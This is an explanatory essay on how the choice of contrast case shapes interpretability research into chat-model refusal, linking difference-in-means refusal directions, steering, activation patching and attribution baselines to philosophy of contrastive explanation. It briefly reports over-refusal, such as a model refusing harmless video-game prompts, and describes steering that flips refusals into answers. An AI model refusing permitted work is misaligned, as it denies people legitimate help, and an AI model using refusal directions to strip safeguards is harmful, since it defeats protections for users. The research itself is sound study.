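# How the choice of contrast case shapes what interpretability says about refusal

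## What does an interpretability study of refusal compare?

A chat model refuses when it declines to carry out a request. If a user types "How do I make a bomb?", a typical assistant built on a large language model replies with something like "Sorry, I cannot help you". Interpretability researchers study the computation inside such models to learn how it produces that reply, including where the model represents the harm, where it selects refusal, and which parts carry out the refusal.

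Researchers can't learn much about refusal by looking at one refused request on its own. When a model processes a question about how to build a bomb, its internal numbers encode that the text is English, that it is a question, and that it is about making a weapon. Nothing labels which numbers relate to refusal, so researchers compare the refused request with something else, called a *contrast case*, and attribute the difference to refusal. Their findings therefore depend partly on the contrast case they choose.

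### How a model comes to refuse

Refusal is harder to define than the bomb example suggests. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, a suite of test prompts, sort replies into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which includes cases where the model declines and then answers anyway. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, judge a reply by what it provides, regardless of what it says it will do. They then sort non-compliant replies by the reason the model gives: none, a lack of ability, the provider's policy, or the wrongness of the act. Interpretability researchers often use a cruder test. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, score a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and check separately for harmful content.

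Models also decline for reasons unrelated to danger. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safety-based refusal from knowledge-based refusal, where the model lacks the facts to answer, as when a user requests the phone number of someone who doesn't exist. Most work on the internals of refusal concerns the safety-based kind.

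Developers train models to refuse during post-training, which follows the initial training on predicting text. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compare three ways to do this. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning adds written reasoning to each safety example about why the request is safe or harmful. Preference optimisation gives the model a preferred and a rejected reply to each prompt and pushes it towards the preferred one. Large developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own replies and a scoring system rewards the better ones.

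The behaviour that the reward favours has changed over time. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used to train its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the intent that the prompt conveyed. In one example, OpenAI's o3 model answered a request for technical figures on igniting a pyrotechnic charge when it was written in neutral engineering language, but refused a request for the same figures when the phrasing was slightly more suspicious. For GPT-5, the company moved to a reward equal to helpfulness multiplied by safety, each scored from 0 to 1, so a reply offering only permissible general information can score well. More replies now fall between full compliance and outright refusal, which makes it harder to sort prompts into "refused" and "answered".

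### Where the numbers come from

A language model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it maintains a vector, often a few thousand numbers long, and it updates these vectors in a series of steps, the *layers*. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, works on each token separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector:

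$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

The formula leaves out some normalisation steps. The running total $x$ is the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so later layers can use what an early layer writes unless something cancels it. An *activation* is any value the model computes while it runs. In studies of refusal, it is usually the residual-stream vector at one layer and one *token position* (place in the sequence).

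The token position at which activations are read also matters. Chat software wraps the user's message in a template, which adds a few tokens after a request such as "How do I make a bomb?" to close the user's turn and open the assistant's. Many researchers read activations at these "post-instruction tokens". *COSMIC* (2025) explains that activations there carry less of the request's particular subject matter, and that the model is by then preparing the first word of its reply.

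### Where the second term enters

The simplest method is subtraction. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the activations within each set, and compute the *difference in means*:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation over the harmful prompts at layer $l$ and position $i$, and $\nu$ is the average over the harmless prompts at the same layer and position. If moving activations along $r$ makes refusal more or less likely, $r$ is a *refusal direction*. The contrast case is $\nu$, so using different harmless prompts changes $r$ even though the bomb question stays the same.

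A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on activations to predict a label, such as harmful or harmless. Its contrast case is the other class in the training data. The probe learns whatever separates the two classes, which could be harm, but also topic or sentence length. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), repeats the standing caution that a probe can read a property off the activations with high accuracy even if the model doesn't use that property.

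In *steering*, a researcher adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, and observes how the output changes. The vector $v$ is often a difference in means, in which case it depends on the contrast case used to compute that difference. Choosing the strength $\alpha$ can involve a second comparison. To measure how much refusal an activation already contains, and therefore how far to move it, the researcher needs a *reference value*, an activation that counts as "no refusal". This could be zero, for example, or the average over harmless prompts. *COSMIC* extracts a reference vector along with each candidate direction for this reason.

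*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with factual recall. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one activation with the saved one. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The prompt that supplies the replacement is the *counterfactual prompt*. If it were an Italian sentence about the Colosseum instead, the same procedure would locate where the model represents the prompt's language. It would no longer show where the model represents the landmark, because both prompts would name the same one. Studies of refusal usually pair a harmful prompt with a harmless one.

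*Attribution* methods divide up an output among the features or components that led to it. A widely used one, integrated gradients, starts from a *baseline* input, moves in small steps to the real input, and adds up along the way how sensitive the output is to each feature. The resulting scores obey a simple sum:

$$\sum_k \text{score}_k = F(x) - F(x')$$

where $F$ is the output of interest (the model's tendency to begin with "Sorry", for instance), $x$ the real input and $x'$ the baseline. A score for the word "bomb" is thus a share of the gap between these two outputs, and a different baseline leaves a different gap to share out.

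A *circuit* is a subset of the model's components, typically attention heads and MLPs, that researchers credit with carrying out a behaviour. They often find it by patching, as Nguyen and colleagues do with 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, so the choice of prompts affects which components are included. To test the circuit, researchers replace the activations of everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which they call *faithfulness*. They must choose a source for these replacement values too.

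### What can stand opposite "How do I make a bomb?"

Take the bomb question as the refused request. The table gives five contrast cases for it.

| Contrast case | What differs from the bomb question | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated harmless prompts, such as "List three benefits that yoga has on physical health" | Harm, refusal, topic and wording | What sets this request apart from everyday requests? |
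| "How do I make a model?" | One word, and with it harm and refusal | What changes when the dangerous object goes? |
| "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?", put to a model that refuses it | Harm and some of the wording; the refusal stays | What does real harm add, if the model declines either way? |
| A harmful request that the same model answers | Refusal and some of the wording; the harm stays | Given a harmful request, what makes the model decline? |
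| The bomb question again, with a reply that opens "Sure! Let me" where the other opens "Sorry I can't" | Only the reply | What distinguishes giving a refusal from giving an answer? |

Unrelated harmless prompts are the easiest contrast case to collect. Arditi and colleagues, whose method many later studies follow, draw theirs from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. Averaging over many prompts reduces the influence of any single prompt's quirks, but not of quirks the whole set shares. Using the same harmless set throughout a study can still help in comparing types of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compute a direction for each of eleven categories of refusal and use one shared pool of benign prompts for ten of them, so any difference among those ten has to come from the refused prompts.

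An edited twin is a harmless prompt with nearly the same topic and phrasing as the harmful one. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, pair "Explain how to make a bomb using everyday items" with the same sentence about a model. Röttger and colleagues pair "kill a person" with "kill a Python process". Good twins take work to write and check. Son and colleagues wrote groups of four prompts, two for the model to refuse and two minimally edited versions for it to answer, and kept a group only if all six models they studied behaved as intended, which cut 269 groups to 213. But even a perfect *matched pair* of this sort can't separate harmfulness from refusal, because the model refuses the harmful prompt and answers the harmless one.

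The Minecraft question and the answered harmful request separate harmfulness from refusal, but which prompts qualify depends on the model. *XSTest* has 25 prompts of the Minecraft type, harmless because of an explicit setting such as a video game. The original Llama 2 chat model fully refused 24 of them and GPT-4 fully refused none, so a study of GPT-4 would have needed other prompts as examples of *over-refusal*. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, by Jiachen Zhao and others, used harmful instructions that were answered without a jailbreak (wording designed to get round a refusal), according to the study's written summary. Joad and colleagues sort prompts into four pools: harmful and refused, harmful and answered, benign and refused, benign and answered. All such sorting depends on the model's own responses. The harmful requests it answers may well be milder or vaguer than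 the ones it refuses, in which case refusal is still not the only thing that varies.

Keeping the prompt and changing the reply avoids this. (Philosophers would call the changed reply a foil, meaning another outcome for the same case, and the other four contrast cases surrogates, meaning different cases with their own outcomes.) *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) takes 100 everyday instructions, such as "Explain dark matter", and appends typical openings of a refusal or of a compliant answer, which yields 10,000 contrasting pairs. *PatchBench* (2026) uses the same design for one of its comparison methods, on the grounds that with identical prompts the extracted direction mainly reflects refusal versus compliance. That seems right, but the researcher writes the opening words, and the 2024 study reads the activations at those words. It therefore compares a model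 that has already begun to refuse with one that has already begun to answer, and may miss the step in which a model settles on one or the other.

Some studies create the contrast by changing activations directly instead of using another request. A researcher can set a component's activation to zero and see how the model's output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and they consider the average over a dataset slightly more principled. That average depends on the dataset, since the mean over harmful prompts still contains whatever those prompts have in common, possibly including the signal for refusal, while the mean over everyday instructions mostly does not. A third option is to add random noise to the vectors that represent the prompt's words, which saves writing a second prompt. But according to *Towards Best Practices of Activation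 Patching in Language Models* (2023), a noised prompt has no well-defined answer of its own. A researcher can compare "Paris" with "Rome" when the second prompt is about the Colosseum, but the bomb question plus noise has no particular reply to compare with the refusal.

### Two ways to disagree

Suppose one team compares the bomb question with the yoga prompts and finds a strong signal in the middle layers. Another team compares it with harmful requests that the model answers, and finds no signal there. Both can be right. If those layers register harm, the signal should appear only in the first comparison, because the requests in the second are all harmful. The findings conflict only if both teams present them as answers to "how does the model refuse?"

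Or the first team may have made a mistake. Perhaps its harmful prompts were mostly "how do I" questions and its harmless ones mostly commands, and the middle layers were responding to the question form. A *confound* is a property that varies along with the one under study, so that the comparison cannot separate them. Son and colleagues say existing collections of refusal prompts differ in topic, domain and style of wording. Harm itself can be the confound when a study targets refusal. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues ask whether the familiar separation between refused harmful prompts and accepted harmless ones reflects harmfulness, refusal or a mix of the two. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the post that first announced the refusal direction, also left this open, allowing that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger".

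When two studies of refusal have results that seem to conflict, either each study has correctly answered its own question or at least one has measured something other than refusal. The results alone don't show which is true.

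## Why does an explanation need something to compare with?

Philosophers have explained how two people can give different answers to the same "why" question and both be right. In one stock example, a peasant blames a famine in India on drought, while an official at the World Health Organization blames the government's failure to stock enough food. Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, suggests that the two are answering different questions. The drought explains why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, when the stores were just as empty but the rains came. The empty stores explain why India has a famine rather than some other country that had the same drought but kept food in reserve.

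The famine had both causes all along. Changing what comes after "rather than" only changes which of them is the right one to mention.

Alan Garfinkel made a similar point in 1981 with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. A priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton said it was because the money was there. The priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. His answer was true, but it didn't help the priest. A researcher who reports that a model refuses a bomb request "because of" activity in its middle layers can likewise answer a different question from the one the reader has in mind.

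### What goes into a "why" question

Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treats an explanation as an answer to a "why" question, and he identifies the question by three things:

$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle$$

$P_k$ is the *topic*, the fact that needs explaining. $X$ is the *contrast class*, a set of alternatives that includes the topic itself. $R$ is the *relevance relation*, which settles what sort of thing counts as a reason. (Van Fraassen and Garfinkel arrived at the contrastive view independently, according to Evolving Thoughts' *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*, a blog post.)

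Van Fraassen's example is the question of why Adam ate the apple. Gijsbers (2011) explains in *Explanation and determination* that "because he was hungry" may be a good answer if the alternative was throwing the apple away, but not if the alternative was eating a different fruit. Speakers can mark the contrast by stress alone, an effect Fred Dretske examined in 1972. Someone who asks why *Adam* ate the apple is probably asking why he ate it rather than Satan or Eve.

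The relevance relation is easier to overlook. Suppose the topic is that a model refused the bomb question, and the alternative is that it answered. One person may want to know what happened inside the network just before the refusal, another what training made the network respond this way, and a third what purpose the refusal serves for the developer. They agree on the topic and the contrast, but an answer that satisfies one will not satisfy the others. Interpretability researchers usually want the first kind of answer.

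Anyone who asks such a question also assumes that the topic is true and every other member of the contrast class is false. Partial refusals can make this assumption false. If "refused" and "answered" both describe a reply, then "why did the model refuse rather than answer?" is based on a false assumption, and the right response is to correct it.

Van Fraassen grades an answer partly by how far it favours the topic over its rivals, and an answer can do this while making the topic itself less likely. Suppose a model would refuse a request with probability 0.5, answer it with probability 0.4, and ask the user to clarify with probability 0.1. Adding a fact about the request changes these probabilities to 0.45, 0.05 and 0.5. Refusal is now slightly less likely, but the odds of refusing over answering have risen from 1.25 to 9. The fact therefore helps explain why the model refused rather than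 answered, but not why it refused rather than asked for clarification, since those odds fell from 5 to 0.9.

In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, another chapter of the same book, van Fraassen calls the word "explains" "radically context-dependent". He also holds that wanting a certain sort of question answered is no reason to think a theory that answers it is more likely to be true. Critics have worried more about his relevance relation, which determines what counts as a reason and which he leaves largely to context. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that he has no adequate way to restrict this relation, so almost anything could count as a reason. For a neural network, the natural restriction is that a reason must be a cause of the behavior. A property that a probe can read but the model never uses doesn't explain the refusal, even if it neatly separates refused prompts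 from answered ones.

### The Difference Condition

Causal accounts of explanation make every explanation selective. David Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, which is always too long to tell in full. A car crash depends on the icy road, the bald tyre, the drunk driver and the blind corner, and each of those has causes of its own. If one person names the tyre as "the cause" and another names the drinking, Lewis thinks they disagree only about which part of the history matters for the inquiry.

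Adding "rather than" to a why-question narrows what counts as an answer. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends, cool weather and plenty of trains was also a cause of the visit, but it doesn't explain the choice because it would equally have been a cause of a trip to Oxford. Lewis's rule is to cite a cause of what happened that would not have been a cause of the alternative, had it happened.

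Lipton gave a counterexample to this rule. Suppose Oxford had invited Lewis too. The Monash invitation would still have caused him to go to Monash and would not have caused a trip to Oxford, so it passes Lewis's test. But it can't explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford, since both had invited him.

Lipton's own rule, the *Difference Condition*, avoids the problem by looking at what was actually missing on the other side. In his wording of 1990, explaining why P rather than Q requires "a causal difference between P and not-Q". That difference has two parts:

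- "a cause of P"
- "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q"

Lipton's standard case involves two men, Smith and Jones. Smith developed paresis, a brain disease that can follow untreated syphilis, and Jones did not. Here P is Smith's getting paresis, Q is Jones's getting it, and not-Q is Jones's not getting it. Smith's untreated syphilis meets the first part of the condition because it is a cause of P. The second part holds if Jones's history contains no corresponding event, which would be syphilis of his own. If Jones never had syphilis, Smith's syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones got paresis. If Jones did have it, Smith's syphilis still caused his paresis but doesn't explain why he got the disease and Jones didn't.

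A good contrastive explanation only has to identify what made the difference, and it doesn't have to show that the outcome was likely. For example, untreated syphilis can explain why one person developed paresis and another person without syphilis didn't, even though most people with untreated syphilis never develop it.

The vaguest word in the condition is "corresponding". Cambridge did not invite Lewis to visit either, but that absence has no bearing on why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Omissions in general raise the same problem. If we say a plant died because the gardener didn't water it, we need a reason not to say it also died because the Queen didn't. Lipton left the problem open, but *Contrastive explanation and the many absences problem* (Lavelle et al., 2013) argues that a small amendment to his condition solves it. The same problem arises in research on refusal when someone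 explains why a model answered a prompt by citing something absent from its activations, because countless other things were absent too.

Lipton notes that the condition closely resembles John Stuart Mill's method of difference, the logic behind a controlled experiment. Mill's experimenter compares a case where an effect occurs with one where it doesn't, and wants the two to share every possible cause except one. Researchers try to achieve this with a matched pair of prompts. A researcher studying refusal has to both find unknown causes, as Mill does, and select among known ones, as Lipton does.

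Some contrasts have no explanation. Lewis argues that if a process is truly a matter of chance, we can explain the outcome by describing what led up to it, but not why it came out one way rather than the other, because the history would have been the same either way. Something similar happens with chat models, which usually pick each word with some randomness, so a model may refuse a borderline request on one run and answer it on the next. Until it picks the first word of the reply, its activations on the two runs are the same, apart from tiny numerical differences. Those activations therefore can't explain why one run led to a refusal and the other to an answer, though they may well explain why the model refuses such a request seven times in ten rather than never.

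### Is a contrast just two explanations in one?

Some philosophers think this view gives too much importance to "rather than". Dennis Temple and David-Hillel Ruben hold that explaining why P rather than Q is simply explaining P and not-Q, a position Gijsbers calls the conjunctive theory.

There is a good case for the view that an explanation doesn't need a contrast. If Smith rather than Jones has paresis, then Smith has it and Jones doesn't, and it's hard to see what third fact is left to explain. Someone who had listed every cause of Smith's illness and every cause of Jones's health would seem to have explained the contrast as well. A defender of this view can also accept that people mention different causes to different audiences. Lewis himself says that every answer to a "why" question is partial. Perhaps people say "rather than" only to tell the other person which part to give.

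Lipton uses a race to argue against one version of the reduction, in which we explain why Johnson won and add that his winning ruled out anyone else's. On this version, whatever explains why Johnson rather than Christie won should also explain why Johnson rather than Williams won, but it may not. Suppose the race was held at high altitude, where Johnson and Williams do especially well and Christie doesn't. The altitude explains why Johnson beat Christie, but not why he beat Williams.

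Lipton also argues that one can explain a contrast without explaining the fact on its own. In a later example, which Gijsbers quotes, Lipton went to see *Jumpers*, a contemporary play, rather than *Candide*. His preference for contemporary plays explains that choice, but not why he went to see *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out at all. John Carroll, who defends the conjunctive theory, replies that the preference does explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*. Gijsbers answers with a theatregoer who hates contemporary plays and loathes older ones even more. That preference still explains the choice of *Jumpers* over *Candide*, but it would be bizarre to offer it as the reason this person went to see *Jumpers*.

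On Gijsbers's analysis, the word "rather" in a question lets the person answering take something for granted. If someone asks "why *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*?", the other person can assume that it was going to be one of the two. Explaining why it was *Jumpers* then also explains why it wasn't *Candide*, so there aren't two explanations to join together. This seems right, and it is useful in practice. Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke. A complete list of the causes of the smoke would be little help to a mechanic, because many of them are also causes of the car's running at all, and removing one might only stop the engine. A language model has parts like that too. If it can't write a coherent sentence without some component, that component is among the causes of "Sorry, I cannot help you", and switching it off would end refusals only by ending all coherent writing. Asking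 why the model refused *rather than complied* keeps such components out of the answer.

The conjunctive theory does better with Smith and Jones. Both could have had paresis, so we can't assume that exactly one of them would get it. Gijsbers thinks there are two things to explain here: why Smith got paresis rather than not getting it, and why Jones didn't get it rather than getting it. He calls this a *contrast of parallels*, and its distinguishing feature is that the explanation applies the same generalisation twice. "People with untreated syphilis, and no others, get paresis" must give the right result for both Smith and Jones.

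Suppose a model refuses "How do I make a bomb?" but answers "How do I make a model?", and a researcher proposes that it refuses whenever its activations lie far enough along some direction. To support this explanation, the researcher has to show that the activations for the first question lie far enough along that direction and that those for the second do not.

### Does causation itself need a contrast?

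Lewis and Lipton treat the contrast as part of the explanation, not of causation itself. On their view, the drought and the empty stores both caused the famine, whichever contrast we choose. Other philosophers build the contrast into causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* distinguishes three ways to do so. A view inspired by van Fraassen adds an alternative to the effect, so that c causes e rather than e\*. A view based on Christopher Hitchcock's work, including a 1996 paper, adds an alternative to the cause, so that c rather than c\* causes e. Jonathan Schaffer adds both, which makes causation a relation with four places. Weber and De Bal quote his 2005 formula: "c rather than C\* causes e rather than E\*", where the capital letters stand for sets of alternatives.

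Suppose a model refuses requests to make a bomb or a grenade but helps with requests to make a cake. On Schaffer's view, the word "bomb" rather than "cake" causes the model to refuse rather than comply, but "bomb" rather than "grenade" does not. On this view, the claim that the word "bomb" causes the refusal is incomplete until someone supplies the alternatives, usually from context.

Defenders of the ordinary two-place view think this confuses what caused an event with how people talk about its causes. They say that whether c caused e doesn't depend on who is talking or what they have in mind. People leave out causes that would be unhelpful to mention, but those are still causes.

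The dispute is far from settled, but researchers don't have to settle it, because on either view they must state the contrast before a reader can tell what they found. Schaffer's four places fit experiments on neural networks well. A researcher who replaces one activation with another and sees the reply change has found that the original value *rather than the replacement* makes the model refuse *rather than comply*. The researcher has to choose a replacement to run the experiment.

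*Causation and contrast classes* accepts a four-place view of causation, but argues that a causal claim is well defined only in "uniform" cases, where either all or none of the alternatives to the cause are suitably related to the alternatives to the effect. Suppose the alternatives to "bomb" are "model", "cake" and "grenade". Swapping in "model" or "cake" would turn the refusal into an answer, but swapping in "grenade" wouldn't, so it isn't well defined whether saying "bomb" rather than one of these causes the refusal. A set of harmless prompts has much the same problem if the model refuses a few of them, and averaging over the set hides it.

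### Two questions about a refusal

Lipton admitted that his condition applies easily only when there are two actual cases to compare. For example, a rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is only one thermometer, so there is no second case to check for a missing event.

The computer scientist Tim Miller dealt with this by defining contrastive explanation within a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that give each one's value in terms of the others. He distinguishes two kinds of question. An *alternative* question is about one situation and has the form "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is a hypothetical outcome called the *foil*. A *congruent* question is about two situations that both occurred and has the form "Why P in this one but Q in that one?", where the second case is called the *surrogate*. (Lipton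 uses "foil" for both.) The answer to either kind is a pair of different values for the same variable or variables, one that helped cause P and one that helped cause Q or would have done so.

A toy model of refusal makes the difference visible. Let $H$ be 1 if the model registers harm in a request, and let $E$ be 1 if the request is explicit. Suppose it refuses only when both are 1:

$$R = H \times E$$

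| Request | $H$ | $E$ | Outcome | What differs from the bomb question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bomb question | 1 | 1 | Refused | |
| Harmless and explicit | 0 | 1 | Answered | Harm |
| Harmful but vague | 1 | 0 | Answered | Explicitness |
| Harmless and vague | 0 | 0 | Answered | Both |

One congruent question asks why the model refused the bomb question but answered the harmless, explicit request, and the answer is that it registered harm only in the bomb question. Another asks why it refused the bomb question but answered the harmful, vague request, and the answer is that only the bomb question was explicit. These answers differ even though the equation and the values for the bomb question stay the same.

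We could instead ask why the model refused the bomb question rather than answering it. Setting either $H$ or $E$ to 0 would have produced an answer, so both remain possible explanations.

Lipton explains why this happens. Asking what made the difference between an event and its absence means asking how things would have been earlier if the event had not occurred, and that question is very vague. If Johnson had lost the race, he might have trained less, or someone else might have run faster. A specific contrast focuses the question, for example on Johnson losing to Christie. It also fixes part of the past, because whatever the two cases share stays the same. Comparing India with other countries that had a drought holds the drought fixed. This works even for similarities that nobody has noticed, which is much of the appeal of a well-matched surrogate.

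For Lipton, the surrogate is second-best. The ideal comparison is between Smith with paresis and the same Smith without it, but nobody can observe that, so people compare him with someone as similar as possible. A researcher studying a language model can get much closer to the ideal. She can run the same prompt through the same model again, change a single activation, and see whether the model still refuses. But she chooses the change herself, so the experiment can show that this change is enough to turn a refusal into an answer without showing that the model would ordinarily come to answer that way.

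Researchers who study refusal ask both of Miller's questions, sometimes in the same paper. They ask the alternative question, why the model would refuse rather than comply, when they compare the bomb question followed by "Sorry" with the bomb question followed by "Sure", or compare the model's scores for those two openings. They ask the congruent question, why the model refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones, when they compute a difference in means between the two kinds of prompt. Many then use the resulting direction to steer the model on a single prompt. If that prompt's outcome changes, the steering provides some evidence that an answer to the congruent question also helps with the alternative one. The difference in means alone can't provide that evidence.

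### Contrasts in machine learning

Miller also did much to bring the idea into artificial intelligence with a 2019 survey of how social scientists understand explanation. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) cite the survey for the finding that people's explanations are typically contrastive, and they use the idea to build a method for explaining models that classify text.

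Such a classifier turns a text into a vector $h$ and then scores each class by multiplying $h$ with that class's own row of weights, $w$. Jacovi and colleagues call the class the model chose the fact, $y^*$, and some other class the foil, $y'$. They subtract one row of weights from the other:

$$u = w_{y^*} - w_{y'}$$

The model prefers the fact to the foil exactly when $u^\top h$ is positive. So everything in $h$ that bears on this particular choice lies along $u$, and the method discards the rest. To test whether the model relies on some feature, the researchers remove the feature and measure how much the fact's share of the probability changes, counting only the fact and the foil:

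$$\delta = \frac{p_{y^*}}{p_{y^*} + p_{y'}} - \frac{q_{y^*}}{q_{y^*} + q_{y'}}$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability before the removal and $q$ is the probability after it. The result lies between −1 and 1. A different foil can give a different result for the same feature.

In one experiment by Jacovi and colleagues, the result depended dramatically on the foil, the alternative answer used for comparison. The model had to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Models often use a shortcut on this task and answer "follows" if all the main words of the second sentence already appear in the first. Jacovi and colleagues removed the information about this overlap and looked at cases where the model had answered "follows". The effect was 0.433 when measured against "neutral" but 0.006 when measured against "contradicts". Word overlap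 therefore explains much of why the model answers "follows" rather than "neutral", but almost nothing of why it answers "follows" rather than "contradicts". Someone who had tried only the second foil might have concluded that the model didn't use the shortcut at all.

Jacovi and colleagues also warn that people reading an explanation tend to supply their own contrast, which may not be the one the method used. In one example, a model reads a short biography and labels its subject a dentist. The words "Medical Center" might help explain why it chose "dentist" rather than "accountant", but they would hardly explain why it chose "dentist" rather than "surgeon". A reader who sees the words highlighted, with no foil named, can't tell which contrast the method used, so Jacovi and colleagues propose stating the foil.

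Readers can misread work on refusal in the same way. A figure that highlights the word "bomb" in a refused request may show how the request differs from a blank input, or from a request about yoga, but most readers will take it to show why the model refused rather than complied.

### When the cases differ in many ways

A result can depend on the contrast and still be correct. In the toy model, harm is the right answer to one question and explicitness is the right answer to another, so a researcher who gave the same answer to both would be wrong about one.

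A contrast also hides whatever the two cases have in common. Hilton (1991) gives the example of the decision to drop the atomic bomb on Japan. The war between the two countries was a necessary condition for the decision, but there would also have been a war if the United States hadn't dropped the bomb, so the war doesn't explain the difference. Likewise, suppose a model has a component that works out what the user wants, and uses it equally for the bomb question and its harmless twin. The component may be necessary for refusal and still not show up in the comparison.

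Comparing cases that have too little in common is the greater danger. Lipton doubts that two real cases ever have just one causal difference, and he doesn't settle what an explanation requires when there are several, which may favor the same outcome or opposite ones. In the last row of the toy table, the bomb question and the harmless, vague request differ in both harm and explicitness. Both differences satisfy the Difference Condition, because each is a cause of the refusal that is missing from the other case. But the comparison can't show that the model refuses only when both are present, because a model that refused every harmful request, or every explicit one, would produce the same two outcomes.

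Real prompts, such as the bomb question and the yoga request, differ in far more than two ways, and averaging over many prompts of each kind doesn't remove the differences that consistently separate the two kinds. To find out which of those differences the model responds to, a researcher needs a contrast case that has some of the bomb question's distinguishing features and lacks the others.

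## How do scores depend on the value they are measured from?

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, complain that most methods for explaining a model's output leave the starting point they measure from unstated. They compare this to a car's speed, which we give relative to the road, usually without saying so, even though the same car may hardly be moving relative to the next car on the motorway.

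In studies of refusal, attribution scores are measured from a baseline input, and an activation's coordinate along a refusal direction is measured from a reference value. Changing the baseline or the reference value changes the corresponding score, even when the model and the prompt stay the same.

### Sharing out the credit for a refusal

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which gives feature $i$ the score

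$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The gradient is how fast the output $F$ changes as feature $i$ changes. The integral averages this gradient along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$, and the formula multiplies the average by the change in feature $i$ from $x'$ to $x$.

The gradient at the real input alone is often misleading, because outputs level off. Suppose a refusal score rises from 0 to 1 as harm goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 at higher levels of harm. At a harm level of 2, the gradient is zero, even though harm accounts for the entire score. Measuring the gradient along the whole path from 0 to 2 captures the rise between 0 and 1.

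The rule that the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ is called *completeness*. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up all the small changes along a path gives the total change. It holds for every baseline, so it doesn't help in choosing one.

Take a toy refusal score with two features. Let $h$ be 1 if the text concerns something harmful and $q$ be 1 if it has the form of a request, and let

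$$f = h \times q$$

"How do I make a bomb?" is the point $(1,1)$ and scores 1. From the baseline $(0,0)$, the path runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The gradient with respect to $h$ is $q$, which equals $\alpha$ on this path, so harm scores

$$(1-0)\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and request form scores the same. From the baseline $(0,1)$, $q$ equals 1 all the way along, so harm scores 1. Request form scores 0 because it doesn't change. The baseline $(1,0)$ reverses the result.

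| Baseline | A text like this | Credit to harm | Credit to request form |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | "The cake is on the table." | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (0, 1) | "How do I make a cake?" | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | "The bomb went off at noon." | 0 | 1 |

For any baseline $(a,b)$, harm gets a score of $(1-a)(1+b)/2$ and request form gets $(1-b)(1+a)/2$. These add up to $1-ab$, as completeness requires. With $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, a correct calculation can give harm any score from 0 to 1, depending on the baseline.

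The model does respond to request form, even though the second row gives it a score of zero. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the formula into the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradient. Between the cake question and the bomb question, the accumulated gradient for request form is 1/2, so the toy score is sensitive to it. But both questions have the same form, so the distance is zero and the product is zero. This is an example of Lipton's Difference Condition, under which what two cases share can't explain why they differ.

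### What does "absent" mean?

Sundararajan and his co-authors justified using a baseline by noting that we blame a cause by imagining its absence. They wanted the output at the baseline to be near zero, so that the scores would add up to roughly the output itself and could be interpreted without reference to the baseline. They also wanted the baseline to contain no signal. A picture of a microscope could be altered to score zero for "elephant", which would meet the first requirement, but the microscope's features would show up in the attributions.

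They suggested using a black picture for images and, for text, replacing every word's embedding (the vector that represents the word) with zeros. No real word has that embedding, but they argued that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero is the natural limit.

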